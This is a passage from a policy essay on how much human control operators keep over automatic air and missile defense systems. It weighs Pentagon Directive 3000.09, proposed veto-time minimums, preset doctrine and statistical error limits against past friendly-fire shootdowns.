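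The cases also provide little evidence about vetoes in automatic mode, since only the F/A-18 engagement began in that mode. In the Iran Air, Flight 752 and Tornado cases, a person decided to fire, and the available evidence suggests that the crews had between about 48 seconds and several minutes. Investigators have not publicly identified the crew that fired at Flight 17, so outsiders do not know what was on their screen or how long they took to decide.

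These objections weaken the argument from speed more than the argument from complexity and trust. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and mostly relied on the computer's label, which fits Bode and Watts's description of an operator who cannot scrutinize the machine.

Their second claim is that air defense has created a norm, an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behavior. They think states have quietly come to accept a small role for the operator, and that this undercuts efforts to write meaningful human control into law. The catalog is weak evidence for this because it mostly records what the systems can do, and a navy may rarely use the automatic mode on a system it owns.

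Practice has also moved in more than one direction. After the 2003 losses, the Air Force took firing authority away from Patriot crews and still held it in 2017. Bode and Watts acknowledge "some tactical changes" but see no fundamental reassessment. To establish the norm, they would need to show that officials accept the operator's small role as appropriate and, preferably, that they cite air defense to justify the same role elsewhere. The Pentagon's written policy provides some evidence of such acceptance.

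### From "positive human control" to Directive 3000.09

The US military has also used the phrase "positive human control", which Hawley says it never clearly defined. Without a definition, nobody can say whether the sea-skimmer case meets this standard. One officer could argue that it does because a sailor was at a console with a hold-fire button, and another could argue that it doesn't because the sailor had only 3 seconds to press it.

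The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not require a person to approve each shot.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. This includes systems that an operator can override, so a ship in automatic mode counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An officer who approves fire at 20 incoming missiles as a group is therefore probably using a semi-autonomous system, but one who authorizes fire at anything above a certain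 speed is not, because that is a general class of targets rather than a specific group.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive spares a supervised defensive system from this review if it meets these conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can intervene to end engagements;
- it selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, rather than people;
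- it provides local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks;
- it protects an installation or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

A separate exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Networked weapons can qualify even if they are not at the installation they protect.

The sea-skimmer case appears to fit this exemption, though it may not meet the requirement that the operator of a supervised system be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the system fails. If the ship fires a self-guiding interceptor at a friendly jet after 3 seconds, the operator can probably stop only the next shot. The Department of Defense does not define unacceptable damage, so a lenient reviewer could decide that stopping the next shot is enough.

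The word "materiel" leaves another gap, because a crewed fighter is military equipment with a person inside. A system designed to shoot down fighters may therefore qualify for the exemption even though its intended targets include people. The exemption is easier to justify for missiles and drones, which carry no crew.

Orbiting interceptors for Golden Dome would be harder to classify as local defense, because a weapon that destroys missiles over another continent is not local in any ordinary sense. On that reading, an automatic boost-phase defense would need senior review even though its operators might have no time to decide.

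Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, legal review and operator training. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The arrangement in the F/A-18 case probably would not have met that rule, because the director thought he was only preparing the launchers.

The exemption partly supports Bode and Watts's claim. American officials have stated in writing that supervised automatic fire is routine enough to skip the highest level of review. But they limited the exemption to defense against equipment, so the text does not show that the same standard has spread to other weapons.

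There is a practical case for exempting these systems from senior review, because the services have used them for decades and ships need protection. But senior officials would have months to study a weapon, while its operator will have only seconds to decide whether to stop it. The directive already requires program staff to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. They could also document how long the operator is expected to have to decide against each main threat, and whether the operator can still abort after launch.

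### Pressure to change the directive

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy's 2023 revision an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that it added explanations and a flowchart but no major new limits.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to make it and required a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the latest update, but a revision under the memorandum may since have changed the requirements described above.

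The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This standard is looser than requiring human judgment over the use of force, because someone can take corrective action after a mistaken shot. A ship in automatic mode would meet the standard if the crew could switch the mode off before the next engagement. But the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment requirement, and it requires respect for the chain of command.

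A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rushed update could pose to American and allied forces. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the use of human judgment. Shorter testing would be especially dangerous for automatic defenses, because a crew with 3 seconds to veto an engagement depends on someone having already found the system's mistakes.

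Congress has also begun to write parts of the policy into law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers under the directive. The notifications may provide little information about missile defense, because a system exempt from senior review does not need a waiver.

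The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defense bill for 2027, finished on June 10. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and specify some of what it involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would need a way for operators to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe for manual control, enough data for monitoring, and records of how they selected targets.

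The draft still sets no minimum time for a veto, so a 3-second veto could satisfy it. Its most useful provision for missile defense may be a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could supply some of the missing records of successful vetoes. The draft's protections are less convincing because it assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

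CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the policy should also treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit missile defense, where the software that combines and labels radar tracks can determine whether a target is engaged before any launcher is involved.

Other militaries use similarly flexible wording. The Cove quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This wording can apply to many weapons, but it also lets a military call almost any window appropriate.

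### A five-second legal minimum

ARI's April 2026 proposal is unusual because it sets a specific minimum time. Congress would require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to time-critical defensive systems.

The evidence for 5 seconds is thin, as the experiments on viewing time showed, and the figure seems to conflict with another of ARI's arguments. ARI argues that with 10 seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless because operators cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that reasoning, 5 seconds is also too short. ARI replies, in effect, that 5 seconds is a minimum meant to preserve some possibility of intervention, and that operators also need training and better displays.

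ARI also expects the rule to make semi-autonomous operation the default. A minimum time alone would not do that, because a system could wait 5 seconds and then fire unless someone objected. To require approval, Congress would have to specify that the system hold fire when nobody answers.

The exclusion removes the cases in which operators have the least time. It would probably cover Patriot too, although ARI uses the 2003 Patriot losses as evidence that human supervision fails. One defense of this choice is that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas ARI is mainly worried about machine-learning systems, which can fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. But the exclusion depends on the weapon's purpose rather than its software, so a future missile defense that used machine learning to classify tracks could also be exempt.

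The sea-skimmer case shows that the exclusion may be broader than necessary. If the ship in automatic mode waited an extra 5 seconds before firing, the operator would have 8 seconds before launch instead of 3. The first interceptor would launch when the missile was nearly 18 km away and meet it about 9 km out. After 3 seconds to check the result, the ship could fire again and intercept at about 3 km, just outside the 2 km minimum. The delay would reduce the safety margin but not the number of shots, because the ship has time for only two successive shots even without it.

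Other defenses, such as Phalanx, would not have time for the wait. Against an ICBM in its boost phase, a 5-second delay would cut an interceptor's reach by about 20 km. Congress could limit the exclusion to cases like these, where tests show that the delay would prevent a needed shot or leave a target out of reach. Defenses against the slower sea-skimmer, which have a 77-second window, would then have to meet the rule.

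ARI's second proposal may help more in the fastest engagements. It would require the military to have a document, before awarding a contract, that records the system's training data, its known failures, and the conditions in which it should not be used. An officer could read this document before turning on automatic mode, when he has far more than 5 seconds.

The table applies the standards to the original case, without ARI's delay. The verdicts assume one missile and an alert operator.

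| Standard | Requirement | Abort possible, up to 15 s | Self-guiding interceptor, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Cognitive clarity and timely intervention | Possibly met | Not met, unless the earlier decision counts |
| Sharkey and Suchman | Deliberation on each target and rapid abort | Marginal | Not met |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Munitions as targets and a human override | Met | Met on paper |
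| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Supervision with override for certain defensive uses | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Bode and Watts | Understanding, scrutiny and the ability to abort | Possibly met | Not met |
| Positive human control | Never clearly defined | Unclear | Unclear |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgment | Probably met | Depends on "unacceptable" damage |
| ARI | 5 seconds before firing | Excluded; otherwise not met | Excluded; otherwise not met |

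### The UN talks

No international treaty on autonomous weapons is in force to settle which of these standards should apply. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members work by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. In 2025 the working draft from the convention's expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the American wording, doesn't specify a required number of seconds. The Cove notes that 42 states supported moving to negotiations based on the draft in a joint statement to the group that September. The group's mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. For missile defense, negotiators would mainly have to decide whether to exempt systems that target munitions, and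 whether exempt systems must give their operators a veto they have time to use.

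## Can decisions made before the attack replace a last-second veto?

An officer setting up automatic mode may have an hour to decide what the system is allowed to shoot at, while the operator may have 3 seconds to stop a shot. Some writers therefore place human control mainly in the earlier decision, when commanders choose which tracks qualify as targets, in what area, for how long and in which mode.

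Navies already make some engagement decisions in advance. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes how the commander of an Aegis ship picks a doctrine for each expected threat, letting the system fire by itself at one kind and requiring approval for another. Commanders also organize the airspace beforehand. Rear Admiral Javon Hakimsadeh, who led a carrier strike group in the Red Sea, said in 2024 that doctrine let his force set up restricted zones and other airspace controls without spending much time working them out, according to 19FortyFive. If friendly aircraft stay out of a zone, the crew has fewer doubtful tracks to judge there.

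*Meaningful human command* compares decisions made before an attack to advance care directives, in which patients choose their medical treatment before they become too ill to decide. Before signing an "advance control directive", commanders would work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Unlike a patient, who risks her own life, a commander risks the life of a pilot who never agreed to it, and so needs stronger evidence that the instructions will work.

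### One doctrine entry in plain words

The entry below is invented, but its speed threshold, missile limit and transponder rule follow the sample Prengaman and colleagues give for the Ship Self-Defense System.

> From 6 p.m. to 8 p.m. today, fire automatically at any unidentified air track in the northern sector that is flying at 500 knots or more, below 300 feet, on a course that will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship. The track must have failed one check of its encrypted transponder code. Use no more than two missiles per track. Do not fire at a track that anyone has marked as friendly. For all other tracks, recommend a shot and wait for approval.

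The printed sample leaves the altitude and the closest distance to the ship blank, and it has no time limit. Officers can fill in both, and they assign each doctrine to a sector around the ship. These limits determine much of what the entry can prevent.

| Situation | Result under the entry |
|---|---|
| Airliner cruising at 35,000 feet | No automatic fire, because it is too high |
| Friendly jet returning low at 300 knots | No automatic fire, because it is too slow |
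| Attack drone at 100 knots | No automatic fire; the crew usually has time to judge it |
| Friendly jet flying low at 550 knots toward the ship with a failed transponder | Automatic fire, unless someone marks it as friendly or vetoes the shot |
| Radar interference that resembles a low, fast missile | Automatic fire, if the computer is confident enough that the track is real |
| Real missile diving from high altitude | No automatic fire, so a slow approval could cost the ship |
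| Crew forgets to turn off automatic mode | Automatic fire ends at 8 p.m. |

A 300-foot ceiling on automatic fire would have excluded the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, which was flying at nearly 18,000 feet. But the battery could not use that ceiling, because ballistic missiles and many anti-radiation missiles come from above. Limits that protect friendly aircraft usually also prevent automatic fire at some enemy weapons.

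The entry also depends on accurate data. The Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 had misaligned its radar by about 105 degrees. A ship with an error that large would apply its "northern sector" rule to a different part of the sky.

### Statistical control of self-defense

The engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) accepted that an automatic system will sometimes act on a false track. In an approach they call statistical control of self-defense, they set a maximum rate of false actions for each step of an engagement. The limit is lower for actions that could cause more unintended damage or cost.

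The Navy classifies the central value, which Prengaman and colleagues call x. The last column here assumes, for illustration, that x is 1,000 hours.

| Action by the system | Acceptable average time between false actions | If x is 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operators, or point a fire-control radar at the track | 24 hours | 1 day |
| Recommend a shot, release decoys automatically, or fire automatically in a quick reaction | x hours | About 6 weeks |
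| Fire the close-in gun automatically | 10x hours | About 14 months |
| Fire missiles automatically in the normal way | 100x hours | About 11 years |

The engineers allowed a false missile launch only one-hundredth as often as a false recommendation. If the acceptable error rate for each step is inversely proportional to the harm, they in effect treated a false launch as 100 times as harmful.

The computer gives each track a score and uses it to apply these limits. The score rises by 1 for every tenfold drop in the rate of false tracks. With x at 1,000 hours, the system could alert the crew at a score of 1.38, recommend a shot at 3, fire the gun at 4 and launch a missile at 5. Officers choose among preset thresholds before the fight, so they don't have to estimate probabilities during it.

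This is a real form of human control, because people decide how much risk to accept and engineers can check parts of the result. At a test site on land, they can count false engagement orders every day without launching anything. But the lowest rates are hard to verify directly. If the acceptable rate is one false missile launch per 100,000 hours, a single site would have to run for about 300,000 hours (34 years) without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets that rate. Engineers therefore have to infer these rates from more frequent events, such as false tracks.

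The table allows the system to fire at a false track 100 times as often in a quick reaction (second row) as in normal automatic fire (last row). If the "Sensitive" setting that officers can choose uses the quick-reaction rate and x is 1,000 hours, the chance of a false launch is 0.2% over two hours and about 51% over 30 days. The setting may therefore be reasonable during an attack but reckless to leave on routinely.

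These limits apply to false tracks, in which the system reports an object that isn't there. The engineers call fire at a real but friendly target "a second very serious case" and rely on automatic identification to prevent it, but they give no acceptable rate for it. Their limits are therefore more relevant to the 2003 F/A-18 loss, which began with a false track, than to the Tornado loss, in which the misidentification of a real aircraft killed the crew.

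### The case against relying on the last second

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thinks the decisive human act is starting the sequence that leads to an attack. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) argues that a weapon may then finish the sequence without further oversight, within the limits people have set. He considers a general requirement for real-time supervision unrealistic and undesirable. Pentagon policy contains no such requirement, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

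Work's main example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them individually would take 40 operators. He fears that requiring such supervision would push commanders back to unguided weapons, which could kill more civilians.

The example supports Work's view of that bomb better than it supports automatic air defense. A person chooses the group of vehicles before the munitions fall, but an officer may turn on automatic mode before any target exists. Work accepts that weapons of the second kind carry a higher risk of hitting the wrong target. He also values being able to return Patriot and Aegis quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. He objects to making supervision compulsory everywhere, but that is compatible with keeping a veto on these systems.

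Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco divides human control into three stages: design, operational planning, and the engagement itself. She considers the most critical planning decision to be whether to use the weapon in a particular environment at all. She doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful control, because a person may be unable to keep up with the machine or may lose concentration during long waits. The way the display words an estimate can also affect the operator's decision. A 95% chance that a target is hostile may lead to a different choice than a 5% chance that it is not, although the two estimates are the same. Trabucco offers the three stages as a way to look for meaningful control but does not claim that they add up to it, so her article does not show that earlier decisions suffice.

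Davidovic argues that oversight can be illusory even when the operator has plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, perhaps because flashing lights on the screen distract them, the developers change the display or the training until operators accept more of those recommendations. An operator's agreement may then reflect the design more than independent judgment.

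Developers could reduce this problem by planting wrong recommendations in the tests, so that a display that encouraged people to accept everything would score badly. They would still have to decide how to count the errors. In a test with 1,000 real missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, all of which the computer recommended attacking, an operator who never objected would be right 99% of the time. A more skeptical operator who saved 8 of the aircraft but also blocked 50 shots at real missiles would be right about 95% of the time. A test that counted only correct decisions would therefore give the higher score to the operator who never objected.

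Her interventions prevent more harm than they cause only if

8F > 50L

where F is the harm from shooting at a friendly aircraft and L is the harm from leaving a missile unopposed. F must be more than 6.25 times L. With the ratio of 4 used in earlier examples, the veto makes the overall result worse. But if the test contained only 100 missiles, she would wrongly stop just 5, and saving 8 aircraft would clearly be worth it. Human intervention is therefore most likely to do harm in a heavy raid with few friendly aircraft about. The danger is not purely theoretical, since a sailor's mistaken "friendly" label destroyed a good interceptor in the 2017 test.

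Work writes that about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets, and that human operators made most of those errors. People also made most of the correct identifications, so this does not show that a machine would have done better. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people and machines on the same targets.

He also blames the Vincennes disaster on overloaded commanders and thinks better automatic processing might have prevented it. That is plausible, since Aegis recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. But this supports giving people clearer information as much as it supports removing the need for their approval.

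### What nobody wrote into the rules

Preset rules can fail when something happens that their writers did not expect. The Ministry of Defence summary reports no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder answered any query during its mission. Patriot's criteria treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so an electrical fault on a friendly jet counted as evidence that it was hostile.

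Planners had foreseen that transponders could fail, and there was a procedure for aircraft without a working one. But the aircrew had to know about the failure to use it, and the cockpit probably did not show it. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended a warning for every type of transponder failure and a test query to every aircraft after takeoff. Both measures can be decided on before an attack, and either could have given the Tornado's crew a chance to use the procedure. The case is better evidence of the danger of poor preparation than of a limit on what preparation can achieve.

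The Patriot case is also weak evidence for the veto, because the crew had about a minute, approved the shot themselves and did not discover the fault either. The Cove concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters given to them, but a crew that trusts the label on its screen works within the same parameters.

Better training has only partly solved the problem. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question Patriot's labels and had them practice with similar incidents. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same sort of mistake still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when operators faced situations they had not trained for. Rules set in advance fail in unexpected situations, but operators often do too.

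ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which proposed the five-second minimum, argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions that make AI models most fragile and operators most prone to automation bias, such as fast engagements and lost communications. That is a good reason to distrust advance approval of a machine-learning system in conditions where nobody has tested it. The argument is weaker against a fixed rule about speed and altitude, because officers can work out beforehand how the rule will behave. Neither model fragility nor automation bias gives an operator more time, so the minimum helps only if the window is long enough for the operator to use.

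Another objection is that crews leave automatic mode on. A careful decision to use it on the first evening of an alert may be out of date three weeks later, when a new squadron of friendly jets arrives. The Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 shows how such a setting can become routine. Hawley writes that officials insisted the system was under human control even when that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

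With an expiry time, such as the 8 p.m. limit in the example, someone has to renew the decision. Renewal can also become a habit, so the officer should have to check what has changed, including flight schedules, transponder codes and faulty equipment. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organizations" such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control centers, where people stay wary even after long periods without trouble. He admits this wariness is hard to maintain.

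### Who may raise the level of automation?

General Guetlein plans for Golden Dome to start with human approval and automate more as the threat accelerates, so someone has to decide when to automate more. In October 2026 Gopalaswamy and Dant objected that he had not said who. They also asked which engagements the system should handle by itself, which it should refuse, and what it should do with a track that could be either a launch or debris. They regard these as questions of authority as well as engineering.

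Time pressure can also affect the decision to authorize automatic mode. If a captain needs two minutes to get permission and a missile will arrive in 90 seconds, permission will come too late. Either a senior commander has to authorize automatic mode before the first launch, on the basis of a warning, or the captain needs authority to turn it on alone. Early authorization risks leaving automatic mode on through a long false alarm, while giving the captain authority leaves the decision to someone who may already be under attack and short of information.

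A computer could raise the automation level by itself, for example when ten hostile tracks appear. But Gopalaswamy and Dant worry that an adversary could learn what triggers the change. The enemy could then send ten cheap drones when civilian air traffic is heavy, hoping that the defense would switch to automatic fire and hit an airliner. Or it could send nine missiles, so that the crew still had to approve every shot. Keeping the trigger secret would help until the enemy worked it out by watching a few engagements.

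Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. A radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The rehearsal is worth copying, but the example is less relevant to automatic fire. A false shot can kill an aircrew, while a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, so by APL's reasoning automatic fire needs a much lower error rate.

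Nuclear command offers a precedent, since states have settled questions of authority there through doctrine and law. For missile defense, such rules could make it easier to lower the level of automation than to raise it. Only a named commander could authorize automatic fire, for a stated area and period, but any officer on watch could suspend it in one sector when a friendly aircraft strayed there, while the rest of the defense kept working. A nervous officer might suspend fire during a real raid, so crews would need to practice both decisions.

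Cowen and Williams suggest automating a system more slowly, over its lifetime. They would require human approval during testing, training and early use, and might then add a period of supervised operation before automating further. That would let commanders see how the system behaves around real traffic before they trust an advance decision about it.

### Where advance decisions are strong and where they are weak

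Work's account of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, shows how much the risk of a mistake depends on a weapon's surroundings. Once someone had activated the mine, it could detect and attack a submarine with no human involvement. Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

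LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, was designed to fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or more if it had used less fuel on the way. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that the risk of a mistaken attack would grow with the area and duration of the search. A data link could have let an operator check its targets, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

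For missile defense, a rough estimate of the same risk is

expected mistakes = n × m × T

where n is the number of friendly or civilian aircraft that pass within reach each hour, m is the chance that one of them meets the criteria for automatic fire, and T is the number of hours in automatic mode. Take m as 1 in 10,000. On the open ocean, with one such aircraft every two hours, a two-hour period gives an expected 0.0001 mistakes. Near a busy airport, with 20 aircraft an hour, ten days give 0.48, or about a 38% chance of at least one mistake if nobody uses the veto.

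Decisions made in advance work well in the first situation because the sky is nearly clear, the criteria can describe missiles that few aircraft resemble, and the officer who wrote the criteria is probably still on watch. A last-second veto would prevent few mistakes and might stop correct shots.

Near the airport, commanders can narrow the criteria, which lowers m but may exempt some real missiles. They can shorten the period, though a long alert may not allow it, and an operator's attention fades during one. They can also reduce n by closing the airspace, which Iran did not do on the night its forces shot down Flight 752. If none of these is possible, they need to require approval for any track that could be an aircraft and allow automatic fire only at tracks that clearly could not be.
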